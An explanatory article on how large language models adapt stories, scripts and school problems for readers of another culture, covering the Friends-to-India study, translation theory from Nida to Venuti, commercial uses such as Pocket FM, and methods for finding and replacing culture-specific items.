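# Cultural adaptation of text by large language models: what gets changed, why, and how it is assessed

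## What it means to adapt a text to another culture

Large language models can rewrite a story or a script for readers in another country. In an invented exchange from an American comedy, one roommate says, "I told my mother I'm cooking the Thanksgiving turkey this year," and the other replies, "You burned a Pop-Tart." A version for Indian readers might have the first roommate say, "I told my mother I'm making all the Diwali sweets this year," and the second reply, "You burned Maggi" (a brand of instant noodles). This version changes the holiday, the dish and the snack, but keeps the promise to the mother and the joke that someone who can't make a simple snack has volunteered to make something difficult.

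Cultural adaptation means changing a text's references, manners and jokes to suit a new audience while keeping its intent. The text comes from a source culture, and its new readers belong to a target culture. Translators adapted texts long before computers, and the linguist Peter Newmark, in a 1988 textbook, called adaptation the "freest" form of translation. In *Translating Across Cultures*, Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) turned it into a defined test for language models. They had three models rewrite dialogues from the American sitcom *Friends* for Indian audiences. Earlier researchers had mostly swapped names in standalone sentences, where a bad replacement could not disrupt a surrounding conversation.

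Adaptation is easy to confuse with literal translation, summary and free retelling. A literal translation would keep the turkey and leave the reader to work out why cooking one is a feat. A summary would report that a hopeless cook has made a rash promise, but would lose the humour. A free retelling could turn the roommates into sisters or let the dinner succeed. The instructions in the Friends study ruled out summary and free retelling by requiring the models to return one line for every line of the original, with the same speakers under the same names. Practice outside research is looser, and scholars have long disputed how free an adaptation may be. The translation scholar Katan, in *Defining culture, defining translation*, treats the border between translation and adaptation as an open problem.

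### One language or two

Rewriting the turkey exchange is intralingual adaptation, because both versions are in English. Interlingual adaptation also changes the language, as when the same script is rewritten in Hindi. The distinction goes back to the linguist Roman Jakobson. According to Katan, Jakobson in 1959 reserved the phrase "translation proper" for work between two languages and classed work within one language as rewording.

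Singh and colleagues deliberately kept both the original and adapted texts in English. If a Hindi version of a joke isn't funny, the model may have misjudged the culture or written poor Hindi, and a single score can't distinguish the two. Using English for both texts mostly rules out the second explanation. This design works because people who share a language can still differ in culture, as English speakers in different countries do in the holidays they celebrate. Singh and colleagues also suggest that interlingual adaptation amounts to intralingual adaptation plus machine translation.

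In practice, translation and adaptation cannot always be separated cleanly. In Chinese dramas set at the imperial court, women of high rank refer to themselves as "bengong", literally "this palace". Translators usually write a plain "I" and let titles, tone and context show the speaker's rank, according to People's Daily Online's *Des problèmes de traduction ?* (2026). If a system translates first and adapts second, and the first step writes "I", the second step's input no longer shows that the speaker was claiming a rank, so it cannot restore that claim elsewhere in the line. Results from English-only tests therefore apply only partly to subtitling.

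### The task as a function

Singh and colleagues define the task formally. A dialogue d is a sequence of utterances, each pairing a speaker with some text. The language model f takes d and a description c of the target culture, and returns a new dialogue, f(d, c), which must suit that culture and keep the intent of d. In the opening example, d is the pair of lines about the turkey, c might be "Indian readers of English", and f(d, c) is the pair about the sweets. The *Friends* study ran its models on 1,110 such dialogues, containing 11,812 utterances. It used *Friends* because the show is so American that a version for India needs many changes.

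The source culture is not among the inputs, so the model has to infer from the text and from c what the new readers will find strange. *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025), a dataset of Indian cultural items with a test of adaptation built on it, gives a second definition that includes both cultures, in which a text x from a source context becomes a text x′ aligned with a target context. The adapted text must preserve the meaning of x and also be "emotionally resonant" for its new audience. This is a more demanding requirement, since a version can be accurate and inoffensive without moving its readers.

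The meaning of "intent" depends on the text. In a sitcom, intent is mostly the joke and the feeling between the characters. Sahoo and colleagues worked mainly with school mathematics problems, where muffins may become parathas but the arithmetic must stay the same.

Both definitions allow more than one correct output. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning across languages, describes a model rewriting moral dilemmas for other cultures before people check and revise the result. In a Korean version, either Naver or Kakao is an acceptable replacement for the technology company Meta. The lack of a single answer key causes most of the difficulty in scoring adaptations. A model asked to adapt a text may also only translate it. Of the two models *MET* tried, Qwen3-32B adapted the dilemmas well, while GPT-4o mainly produced direct translations.

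### What is foreign, and how deep it goes

The parts of a text that need changing are its culture-specific items: words, phrases, customs or jokes that are foreign to the target culture, whatever their origin. Singh and colleagues give the example of sausage, which is common in both the United States and Britain but foreign in India, so a line that mentions it may need changing for Indian readers but not for British ones. The annotators who marked up the *Friends* scripts looked for slang, insults and taboo subjects as well as food and festivals.

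The Friends study borrows a scheme from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall to sort the obvious items from the subtle ones. In *The Silent Language*, Hall (1959) divided culture into technical, formal and informal levels, after observing with a colleague how Americans handle time. People learn the technical level from explanations that come with reasons. They learn the formal level through correction, as when an adult tells a child "Boys don't do that" in a tone that allows no alternative. They pick up the informal level by imitation, often without noticing that they are learning. When Hall asked Americans who were about to go abroad for the rule on when to call someone by their first name, they would offer a few vague rules and then flounder.

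| Level | Hall's example from time | In the turkey exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical (visible) | The system scientists use, with terms a layperson may not know | The names "Thanksgiving" and "Pop-Tart", which a footnote could explain |
| Formal (semi-visible) | The time everyone knows and takes for granted | The custom that families gather for the holiday and someone must cook |
| Informal (unconscious) | "Awhile", "later", "in a minute" | How rude a friend may be about your cooking before it stops being friendly |

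Translation scholars usually draw the three levels as an iceberg, with the technical level above the water, the formal partly under it and the informal out of sight. Hall's 1959 book mentions the iceberg only as a teaching aid for an older, two-level theory that had proved inadequate. Hall held that all three levels are present in any situation and that one of them dominates, whereas the iceberg suggests that each item has one fixed depth. Thanksgiving, for example, is at once a word, an obligation and a mood. A model that replaces it with "Diwali" has adapted the word, but whether it has also adapted the obligation and the mood depends on what the characters then say to each other.

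The aim of translation also changes with depth. According to Singh and colleagues, a translator working at the technical level tries to carry terms across with as little loss as possible. At the formal level, the translator tries to make the text serve its purpose in the target culture, even if the result is less faithful. They say the informal level cannot be taught and makes a translation artistic rather than mechanical. Their own study deals mainly with the first two levels, so a model could do well on it by adapting every dish and festival correctly, even if the characters still teased one another the way New Yorkers do.

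### A country in place of a culture

The description c has to be in a form a model can process, and in the Friends study it is little more than the words "Indian culture and audience". The researchers used country as a proxy for culture, which they could not measure directly. The choice was practical, because publishers and broadcasters often address a national audience and many items are familiar across India.

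*CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on language technology and culture, found that 72.8% of the papers it covered used language as the main proxy for culture, 22.2% used a country or region, and 5% used anything else. But language can't serve as the proxy in intralingual adaptation, where the original and adapted texts are in the same language. Distinguishing American readers of English from Indian ones requires another proxy, and nationality is the most readily available.

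Treating a country as a single culture leaves out local differences. India has 28 states and eight union territories, and Sahoo and colleagues point out that Assam alone is home to communities such as the Bodo, Rabha and Karbi, each with its own customs and language. Diwali is a safe festival to use in a text for a national audience, but it would be a poor fit for a Christian family in Meghalaya. Singh and colleagues concede that their choice favours the popular parts of a culture and may neglect local ones.

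*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) extends this objection. Drawing on the anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson, it treats nation states as political constructions that migration, colonial history and trade keep reshaping, not as natural cultural units. It also gives examples of coarse labels. One benchmark groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single heading, and another equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

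In roughly 37% of the papers surveyed for *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), researchers acknowledged that their proxy for culture was limited or too coarse, and in 28% they specifically mentioned variation within the group. How much the coarseness matters depends on the task. A sitcom on national television is made for the whole country, so a reference that most viewers recognise is about the best anyone can do. But for a schoolbook in Assam, "India" is too broad a target culture.

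### What adaptation is for

The most basic purpose of adaptation is to make a text understandable. A reader who has never seen a Pop-Tart doesn't know that it is hard to burn one. Another purpose is to make the text relatable, which takes more than understanding. Many Indian viewers know what Thanksgiving is from American films but have no memories attached to it. Adapters also try to avoid giving offence, by softening insults or sexual remarks that the new audience would find unacceptable. And they try to keep the emotional effect, so that a funny scene stays funny. These last two aims conflict when the offensive remark is what makes the scene funny.

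The balance between emotional effect and factual accuracy depends on the kind of text. Singh and colleagues list subtitles and dubbing, advertising, corporate training, children's storybooks, and medical and legal documents as uses of cultural adaptation. Emotional effect comes first when adapting a film, but factual accuracy is the priority for a consent form, and Singh and colleagues warn that language models may not guarantee it.

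A person gives the model these aims in a prompt, a written instruction. In the Friends study, researchers prompted the model to replace what is foreign to Indian culture without weakening the humour, and included two original dialogues with finished adaptations for it to imitate. They scored the results with a model judge, a second language model (Mixtral) prompted to rate the first model's output. *The Art of Asking* (2025), which adapts instructions to make training data for models in many languages, uses a more cautious prompt. This prompt limits changes to references that "would feel unnatural or out of place", which the model should replace with a well-known local equivalent or, if none exists, paraphrase.

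### Adaptation in commercial use

The best-documented commercial case is Pocket FM, a company in Bengaluru that publishes long audio serials in short episodes. By August 2025, its tools translated stories and adapted names and cultural phrases for each region, according to Storyboard18's *Pocket FM leverages AI to become the 'Netflix of Audio'* (2025). On 5 March 2026, it announced a partnership with OpenAI. Business Today's *Pocket FM partners with OpenAI to expand AI-driven audio storytelling* (2026) reports that Pocket FM will add OpenAI's models to the production system used by more than 300,000 creators, to help them write, localise and publish series faster. CMOtech Asia noted that the companies did not say which models.

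The company credits the tools with large gains. It told Storyboard18 that monthly revenue in Germany rose significantly after it had struggled to engage listeners there, and that it now needs under three months to establish itself in a new market, down from 12 to 18. It also said that shows made with its AI tools had brought in $7 million in the United States over a year. These are the company's own figures, and they combine the effects of several changes. The tools also suggest endings and add drama between characters, and some of the German shows contain more AI-written text than human-written text. The revenue therefore doesn't show how much the adapted names and phrases contributed, or whether German listeners found them convincing.

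Some of what Pocket FM describes is also hard to fit within the definition of adaptation. Its founders told Outlook Business, in *Inside Pocket FM's Script of Becoming a 'New-Age Disney'*, how their software would help a writer adapt *Brahma Yudha*, a story rooted in Indian mythology, for American listeners, perhaps by drawing on Greek mythology or Viking legends instead. Unlike renaming a character, replacing the gods probably changes the plot, because the gods' desires and actions drive events in such a story. The result may be closer to a free retelling.

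Chinese producers of micro-dramas, serials in very short episodes made for phones, have the same commercial aim but can change less. People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and not a neutral source on Chinese exports, presents AI as helping these dramas win foreign viewers. In its example, a court lady who calls herself "this palace" says "I" in translation. The translators choose a neutral word instead of a local equivalent, which makes sense for a visual format. An audio serial can move its heroes to Valhalla by changing the script, but viewers of a micro-drama can see that the palace is in China.

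## Deciding how much of the text to change

Before rewriting starts, whoever commissions an adaptation has to decide how much of the text may change. An Indian version of the turkey exchange could keep Thanksgiving and trust viewers to know it from films. It could say "the big holiday dinner", which isn't tied to any country. It could switch to Diwali sweets, or move the whole story to Pune, with new names, jobs and family quarrels. A model given no guidance will still use one of these approaches, and perhaps switch between them from one scene to the next.

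Translators have disagreed for centuries about how much of a text to change. Singh and colleagues recount that translators in 17th-century France updated Greek and Latin classics by cutting vulgar passages and replacing dated references with modern ones. These smooth, inoffensive translations became known as *belles infidèles*, "the beautiful, unfaithful ones".

### The same effect on a new reader

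The best-known argument for adapting freely comes from Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation. In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) distinguished two kinds of equivalence a translator might aim for. Formal equivalence matches the message, sentence for sentence and concept for concept. Dynamic equivalence, which he later renamed functional equivalence, aims to match the relationship between the message and its readers, so that new readers respond to the text much as the first readers did.

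His example is a line in Paul's letter to the Romans, which tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a footnote explaining that this was a customary greeting at the time. The English translator J. B. Phillips wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around", which an English congregation could follow without a footnote or embarrassment. But Phillips's version drops the word "holy", and someone who read only that version would not learn that early Christians greeted each other with a kiss.

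Nida still wanted a translation, not a new text. He defined the goal as the "closest natural equivalent" of the original, and he thought some things would stay foreign whatever the translator did. For instance, when Jesus rides into Jerusalem, his disciples spread branches on the road. In many parts of West Africa, people sweep the path clean for a chief, and throwing a branch in his way is a serious insult. A translator can't fix this by choosing a better word, because the foreign element is an event in the story. Nida's remedy was a footnote, but a sitcom audience, unlike readers of scripture, won't tolerate one.

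He also conceded that translators do not always know how the original audience responded, which is awkward for a theory that requires the same response. This matters less for a recent comedy than for a text two thousand years old, because the comedy's recorded laughter gives at least a rough idea of which lines were meant to be funny.

### Purpose first

*Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (Reiß and Vermeer, 2014), the English edition of a 1984 German book, drops the demand for equal effect. The general theory is Hans Vermeer's, and he named it after *skopos*, the Greek word for purpose. Its main rule is that a translation is a function of its purpose (Trl. = f(sk)). A second rule makes the purpose depend on the recipient (Sk = f(R)). The book calls these "pseudo-formulas", and they describe an order of decisions rather than a calculation. The audience determines the purpose,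 which then determines the method.

One of the book's examples, taken from two other scholars, is a German newspaper obituary. If the translation is meant to show British readers what German obituaries are like, the translator keeps all the elaborate wording. If it is meant to tell people that someone has died, the translator writes the kind of notice that British papers print. Both versions are correct, so skopos theory doesn't always favour free adaptation, although people often cite it as if it did.

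Reiß and Vermeer use the *Iliad* to show why a translator might give up on equal effect. Homer's contemporaries, they point out, enjoyed it roughly as people now enjoy television soaps, but hardly any adult reads it that way today. Reproducing the verse faithfully makes the original effect even harder to achieve, because the strange metre slows the suspense. Translators may be unable to recreate that effect, or may have to give the text a different function to do so.

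One worry is that translators could excuse any change by citing a purpose, such as selling more episodes. Werner Koller complained that the theory made the boundaries of translation steadily vaguer. Reiß and Vermeer require purposes to be justifiable but don't say to whom. Christiane Nord, a former student and colleague of both, partly addressed this with a principle she calls loyalty, under which the translator has obligations to the author and the audience as well as to the commissioner.

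Nord's English translation of their book shows what she means. The German text criticised a fault in three German translations of the *Odyssey*, which few English readers could have checked. Nord replaced these with English translations by Butler and Murray that contain the same fault. This kept the argument intact and let English readers follow it, though they lost the evidence about the German versions, and only that. She marked changes of this kind in the text or in a note.

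### The case for keeping the foreign

Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and scholar, made the best-known argument on the other side in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995). He calls it domestication when a translator makes a text conform to the readers' own culture, and foreignisation when the translator deliberately leaves signs that it comes from elsewhere. He argues that publishers and readers of English prize fluency, and that a fluent translation gives readers the illusion that they are reading the original, so they don't notice the translator's choices. The readers' own values then hide those of the foreign culture, and translators earn little credit or money because their work goes unnoticed.

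Nida had quoted with approval an 1820 remark that a translation's language "ought never to attract attention to itself", which is close to what Venuti objects to. The two men disagreed openly at a conference at Binghamton University in 1991, and the argument about Nida has continued since. A Bible that reads as if it had always belonged to its new readers is useful to an organisation trying to convert them. *In the Name of Nida* (Korak and Schögler, 2025) examines how Nida's reputation among translation scholars helped to legitimise evangelical missionary work.

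According to *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996), Peter Newmark thought Nida put readers too far ahead of the author. For what Newmark called expressive texts, where the author's own way of putting things matters most, he wanted a more faithful translation even if some readers wouldn't understand it.

Another argument for caution, a practical one, is that local words bring their own meanings. *The Mystery and Mirage of Equivalence*, an article on Bible translation and Christian mission, quotes a local translator's first draft of John 3:16 from Burkina Faso, in which God wants to possess the earth and people whom his son deceives become wandering ghosts. Diwali is a far milder case, but it too comes with gods and stories that nobody in the turkey exchange had in mind.

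Defenders of adaptation can reasonably answer some of this by pointing out that a viewer who needs a footnote to understand a joke has not had the experience that American viewers had, so keeping the turkey loses the comedy. Reiß and Vermeer can also treat foreignisation as one more purpose, suitable whenever somebody wants it. This seems right as far as it goes, but someone persuaded by Venuti can answer that publishers usually set the purpose and like fluency, so deferring to purpose will in practice mean deferring to publishers.

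It also matters whose culture is being adapted, and for whom. Venuti was writing mainly about translation into English, where a dominant culture absorbs other people's books. An Indian version of *Friends* adapts a work from the dominant culture instead, and it is hard to see how that harms American culture. Pocket FM's suggestion of replacing the gods of *Brahma Yudha* for American listeners is much closer to what he had in mind. Such changes could affect how outsiders see a culture if they were repeated across thousands of stories.

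### What models do when nobody decides

Newmark offered translators two methods that stop short of full adaptation, such as moving a story to the reader's own country. Semantic translation stays close to what the author wrote. Communicative translation gives priority to what the reader will understand and how the text will affect them. The difference is usually one of emphasis.

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, turned the two methods into prompts. Their benchmark, CanMT, contains sentences from novels such as *The Great Gatsby* and *Don Quixote*, paired with professional translations, in 12 language directions. In the semantic prompt, they told models to preserve the meaning and discouraged paraphrase and additions. In the communicative prompt, they asked for a natural, culturally appropriate translation that served the same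 function as the original. A model judge, GPT-5-nano, scored the output from 1 to 7 on five dimensions. The communicative prompt tended to improve fluency and function, while the semantic prompt favoured accurate transfer of meaning, which is roughly what Newmark would have predicted.

When the prompt did not specify a method, the models' translations resembled the semantic versions more closely. Extra reasoning did not obviously change this. When Yuan and colleagues let Qwen3 models and Seed-X, a specialised translation model, reason before answering, fidelity improved most and naturalness least. So anyone who wants a freer version probably has to ask for one. The newest models in these tests, Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from late 2025, and all the tests involved translation between languages, so the default may be different for current models or for rewriting English text in English.

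CanMT's scoring examples also contain a sensible compromise. A Chinese saying, literally "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives", should become "speak of the devil", because English has an idiom with the same meaning. But a woman playing the pipa, a Chinese lute, should still play a pipa in the translation, because the story is still set in China. The version that gives her a banjo counts as the worse translation.

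### Rubber ducks and rice balls

*More on AI Translation*, a post on the blog languagehat (2025), reprints an account by Victoria Livingstone, who used to check translations between Spanish and English. Her team had to produce Spanish text for an American television notice that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies", over a picture of thousands of swirling yellow ducks. A colleague from Mexico City found a literal "patitos de hule" bizarre as the central image of a public warning. Rubber ducks are an iconic toy in the United States but, she felt, not in Mexico. As Livingstone remembers it, they settled on "juguetes" (toys).

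The change removed the oddity and still fitted the picture, since ducks are toys, but it made the line duller. A bolder translator might have chosen a toy that Mexican children love, but then the words would not have matched the picture. When Livingstone gave the sentence to ChatGPT in 2025, it translated the ducks literally. She had asked for a translation without mentioning the audience or the picture, so this is weak evidence about what the model could have done with a proper brief.

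The English dub of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* made a bolder change, calling rice balls doughnuts. American children knew what doughnuts were, so the scene needed no explanation. But the rice balls were still on screen, so anyone who recognised them could tell the dialogue was wrong, and children who didn't missed an easy chance to learn what a rice ball is.

### What readers prefer

Much of this argument depends on how readers react, and there is little evidence about that. Singh and colleagues reason that the more local a text becomes, the more likely audiences are to accept it. This is plausible, but they assumed it in their scoring and did not test it by giving audiences versions that kept different amounts of the American content.

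Readers can understand a translation perfectly well and still not want it, as stories collected by Nida himself show. *The Sociolinguistics of Translating Canonical Religious Texts* (Nida, 1994) describes a high-school girl who opened a plain modern translation and told her mother, "This must not be the Bible; I can understand it." A Guatemalan translator of the New Testament objected that if the meaning became too clear, it would no longer be religion. Russian Baptists declined to revise their antiquated Bible because its language marked them as a group. These anecdotes are about scripture, where people expect some mystery, so they are weak evidence about comedy. Nida concluded that a religious text usually needs several translations, because study, private devotion and public worship make different demands.

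A convincing test would give comparable groups of readers the same story in two versions, one adapted and one with its foreign details intact, and measure what they understood, whether they laughed and whether they wanted more. Both versions would have to be equally well written, or readers might just prefer the better prose. Neither CanMT nor Pocket FM's German revenue provides such a test. A model assigned CanMT's scores, and bilingual annotators checked a sample. Until there are more direct comparisons, a commissioner who can afford it should show two versions of one episode to a few dozen people from the intended audience.

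### How the kind of text changes the answer

Adapters can replace almost any object in a sitcom as long as the joke and the relationships survive. They can change even more in an advertisement because the sponsor usually cares about the sale, not the original wording, although the pictures may limit how the text can change.

Deciding how much to change is harder for children's stories. Nida lists children's limited vocabulary and cultural experience among the reasons for giving them a different translation, which favours replacing more. But many parents buy foreign stories so that their children will meet something foreign. A translation's purpose can also require cuts that would be indefensible elsewhere. Reiß and Vermeer mention that critics could fault a children's edition of the *Arabian Nights* for keeping passages likely to harm children.

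Changing the story in a school mathematics problem can also change the arithmetic. Suppose muffins cost three dollars each in the original. Replacing them with parathas at three rupees each keeps the calculation the same, but the price is absurdly low, and a realistic price would change the answer. The adapter has to know whether the exercise tests multiplication by three specifically or multiplication in general.

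Medical and legal texts leave the least room for change because accuracy comes first, and errors in them can be ridiculous as well as dangerous. Livingstone recalls an old Google Translate version of a health insurer's leaflet that translated the company's acronym, HIP, as the joint and offered a programme for "asthma of the hip". ChatGPT translated the phrase correctly in 2025. Cultural adaptation adds the risk that a fluent replacement can be false. A leaflet about diet after surgery can suggest dal instead of chicken soup if a clinician agrees that it suits the patient, but a contract can't replace a Delaware court with one in Delhi, even if its readers are more familiar with the Delhi court.

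### The adaptation brief

Translators call the client's instructions a brief. Skopos theory starts from the brief, since Reiß and Vermeer hold that nobody can set a purpose without first being able to assess the audience. The brief matters at least as much for a language model, because the client won't get a call asking what the text is for. The table gives possible answers for two invented jobs.

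| Question | The turkey exchange, for television | A school mathematics problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is it for? | Viewers of English-language comedy across India | Ten-year-olds in Assam |
| What is the text for? | Making them laugh | Practising division |
| What must not change? | The rash promise, the insult and the friendship | The quantities, the operation and the answer |
| Does the setting move, or only the wording? | The setting moves to Pune | The setting moves to a local market |
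| Has the author agreed? | The owner of the script has approved a new setting | The publisher permits local editions |

The purpose of a translation determines what must not change. Reiß and Vermeer say that for a translator who treats the first chapter of Genesis as a magical text, the sound of the words matters more than their meaning. A translator of comedy should preserve the characters. Nida wanted each one to keep the individuality the author gave them, including signs of social class.

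People tend to skip the question of where the adapted text is set. If a model is told to keep the speakers' names and replace what is foreign to India, as in the Friends study, it can produce a Chandler Bing who celebrates Diwali in a city that is no longer clearly New York or anywhere else. That is acceptable in an experiment, but in a series it would soon cause problems, such as when a character mentions the weather or takes the subway.

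The author's agreement is partly a legal matter, but it also settles questions that can't be settled from the text, since an author may care a great deal about one custom and not at all about another. Reiß and Vermeer want translators to consult the author as far as possible. When the author is dead or unreachable, the commissioner can at least tell readers what has changed, as Nord does.

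## Finding culture-specific items and replacing them

Once the brief sets how much of the text may change, someone has to pick out what will be foreign to the new audience and find replacements.

### How the Friends study marked its scripts

Singh and colleagues kept *Friends* conversations of up to 15 utterances, which left 1,110 dialogues with 363 speakers. Three annotators from India, all familiar with American culture, marked each culture-specific item by hand, gave it a category and rated how foreign it was. They discussed the items until all three agreed, and were told to consider a broad Indian audience instead of their own tastes. They marked 3,192 occurrences, roughly one for every four utterances. Discussion may well produce better labels than a vote, but the final labels don't show how often the annotators disagreed at first.

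| Category | Examples from the scripts |
| --- | --- |
| Ecology | The Grand Canyon, the Alps, sage branches |
| Material culture | Meatball sub, hamburger, *Soap Opera Digest* |
| Social culture | Thanksgiving, Halloween, bridesmaids |
| Institutions, organisations and ideas | Wendy's, FICA, the actor Alan Alda |
| Gestures and habits | "Cha-ching", jazz hands |
| Slang or figure of speech | "No snap in his turtle" |
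| Offensive content | "Go to hell" |
| Socially sensitive or taboo topics | Sex, nakedness, pornography |
| Humour | Knock-knock jokes |

The first five categories come from Newmark's 1988 textbook and sort items by what they are. Singh and colleagues added the other four, which sort items by why they might need changing, so one item can belong to two categories. For example, Rachel looks at her first pay slip in the show and asks who FICA is and why he is getting all her money. FICA is an American payroll tax, so the word names an institution, but the joke also depends on it.

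The foreignness level runs from 1 to 3. Level 1 items, such as pizza, chocolate, cricket and coffee, came from abroad but are now ordinary in India, and the study left them out of its analysis. Indians may recognise level 2 items without feeling that they belong to everyday life. Examples are sushi, tacos and beer, along with Christmas, Superman and cheesecake from the scripts. Level 3 items, such as rodeos, graham crackers and Thanksgiving, are largely unfamiliar. The ratings depend a good deal on which Indians the annotators had in mind, since few people in Goa would consider beer or Christmas partly foreign.

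Singh and colleagues then gave the dialogues to three open-weight models from Meta: Llama-2 70B, released in 2023, and Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B, released in 2024. The judge model, Mixtral, compared each adapted utterance with its original and listed the significant changes. It found 3,256 edits by Llama-2 70B, 5,747 by Llama-3 70B and 12,177 by Llama-3 8B. The total for Llama-3 8B is nearly four times the number of items the annotators had marked, so this model, the smallest of the three, must have changed many things that weren't foreign. In one scene it renamed Monica Geller "Nalini Goyal", although its instructions were to leave the characters' names alone.

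### Why automatic detection missed so much

Marking culture-specific items by hand is slow, so Singh and colleagues considered an automated method that other researchers had published in 2023. On the *Friends* scripts, though, it tagged only a fraction of what an adapter might want to change.

Culture-specific items are hard to find automatically, partly because an item's origin doesn't show how familiar it is. A program can look up where pizza comes from, but it also needs data on whether Indians now order it routinely, and this changes as people migrate and restaurant chains open branches. Many items also aren't the names of things. The annotators marked "spill coffee grounds" at level 2, for example, and no encyclopaedia has an entry for that. A current model, prompted to read a script as an Indian viewer would, could probably find many more items than the 2023 method did, though people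 would still have to check for items it had missed.

Human inspectors of the moral-dilemma benchmark in *MET* worked from a checklist. The part on cultural adaptation starts with whether the situation could happen in the target culture at all. It then covers Newmark's categories, followed by idioms and symbols, and finally units, currency and number formats. Only 264 of the 345 situations in the English source remained in the Chinese version, because the researchers removed those that were irrelevant to the culture or that the model had adapted badly.

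Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, tested which items models change when the prompt does not specify any. They asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions from mid-2025, to translate 60 American school mathematics problems into seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy and adapt them for pupils in the target country. They then traced 6,489 items from source to translation and gave each type of item a balance score, the share that the models localised minus the share that they kept. The score ranges from 1 (always localised) to −1 (always kept).

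Currency names scored 0.94, people's names 0.92 and foods 0.79. Jobs, shops and units of measurement scored near zero, while roles such as "student" scored −0.98, and the models never changed "breakfast". Keeping "student" makes sense because there are students everywhere, but the models also kept "third-graders", although Indian pupils are in "Standard 3" and Pakistani pupils in "Class 3". School years are easy to miss because they look less obviously cultural than festivals. The two annotators did not read Bengali, Italian or Sicilian and relied on back-translations and colleagues for those languages, though deciding whether a name has changed takes less fluency than deciding whether the new one is right.

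### Davies's seven strategies

An adapter can handle a culture-specific item in several ways. Singh and colleagues sorted their models' edits with a scheme from Eirlys Davies, who in 2003 studied how translators had handled the Harry Potter books. The Harry Potter examples in the table come from Dukmak's account of Davies's work in *The treatment of cultural items in the translation of children's literature* (2012). The Indian examples come mostly from Singh and colleagues' instructions for Mixtral.

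| Strategy | Harry Potter in translation | American English for Indian readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preservation: keep the item | The French version keeps the word "pub" | The model leaves "Thanksgiving" as it is |
| Addition: keep it and explain | In French, Harry asks what a prefect is and Ron tells him | "Wendy's" gains the words "an American international fast food restaurant chain" |
| Omission: drop it | Yorkshire pudding vanishes from the French Christmas dinner | "A taco from Taco Bell" becomes "a taco" |
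| Globalisation: use a neutral word | "Rock cakes" become biscuits in French | "Kimono" becomes "traditional garment" |
| Localisation: use the closest local equivalent | Christmas cake becomes *bûche de Noël* | "Sausage" becomes "kebab" |
| Transformation: use something familiar but different | A vomit-flavoured sweet tastes of rubbish instead | "Football game" becomes "local cricket match" |
| Creation: add an item where there was none | The cat Mrs Norris becomes "Mrs Purr" in Italian | An invitation to the beach gains "and do yoga" |

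All three Llama models used localisation most, then transformation, with globalisation very close behind. They rarely used addition or omission. This suits a sitcom, where an added explanation would spoil the line, and the prompt required one adapted utterance for each original one. Books have more room for explanations. A Chinese translation of Harry Potter, for example, uses a footnote to tell readers where Kent, Yorkshire and Dundee are.

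Mixtral classified the changes by strategy, but the boundaries between the strategies are blurry. Its instructions listed replacing Mentos with paan, a betel-leaf chew, as localisation, but replacing Mentos with namkeen, a savoury snack, as transformation. They also listed changing "Greek yoghurt" to "curd" as globalisation, although "curd" is what many Indians call yoghurt. The ranking of strategies by frequency is therefore more reliable at the bottom, where two of them hardly occur, than at the top.

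### Earlier attempts to find counterparts

Researchers adapted single names before they tried whole dialogues. In *Adapting Entities across Languages and Cultures*, Peskov, Hangya and colleagues (2021) asked who the German equivalent of Bill Gates would be. They gave the example of a German sentence about Angela Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE, a fast train. In an extreme American adaptation, Joe Biden eats a Boston Cream from Dunkin' Donuts on the Acela. Each replacement has the same role as the original: a national leader, a filled pastry named after a city, a mid-priced bakery chain and a slightly upmarket train.

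Their simpler method used Wikidata, a database that stores facts about the subjects of Wikipedia articles as properties and values. For example, Merkel's "political party" property has the value "Christian Democratic Union". No American politician shares that value, so the program ignored values and looked for an American with the same set of properties. One result was Woodrow Wilson, who also had a party, a doctoral adviser, a religion and awards.

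The other method used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. To replace the American part of "Bill Gates" with a German one, the program took the name's embedding, subtracted an average for the United States, added an average for Germany and looked for the nearest German words. It offered Congstar (a mobile phone brand), Alnatura (an organic supermarket chain) and GMX (an email provider). These are connected to business, as Gates is, but none of them is a person.

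A variant that learned from a few human examples did somewhat better. On one list of Americans, its top five suggestions included 28.6% of the counterparts people had chosen, compared with 3.0% for the Wikidata method. Professional translators preferred the human suggestions to all the automatic ones, but they gave even the human suggestions an average rating between "related" and "similar" on a five-point scale.

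When Peskov and colleagues collected German counterparts for Bill Gates, people disagreed because they had different things about him in mind. Their answers included Carl Benz, who founded an industry, Dietmar Hopp, who co-founded a large business software company, and Andreas von Bechtolsheim, who went to Silicon Valley. Everyone agreed that Bavaria is the German California. Nobody found a clear counterpart for Superman, since Germans already know him.

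In 2024 Yong Cao and colleagues built resources for adapting recipes and compared their own method with language models. Recipes are harder to adapt than names in one respect, because the new ingredients also have to work together when cooked. *Cultural Adaptation of Menus* (2024) sorted Chinese dishes from restaurant menus into fine-grained types to see which kinds caused problems. Earlier experiments with single names had already shown the main difficulty, which is that a name like Bill Gates usually has no best counterpart without the sentence it appears in.

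### What a replacement has to match

Language models make it easy to find a plausible replacement for almost any culture-specific item. Choosing a good one requires understanding the purpose the original serves in its scene, which differs by type of item.

An Indian name can suggest a religion, a region, sometimes a caste and often an age, so a model that names a character "Rohan" may also be giving him several of these traits. Llama-3 8B changed a line in which Paolo sends Rachel shoes from Italy to one in which Rohan sends her sandals from Jaipur. The sandals fit, because Jaipur is known for its footwear. But Paolo is the glamorous foreign boyfriend in the show, and a Rohan from Jaipur isn't foreign to an Indian audience.

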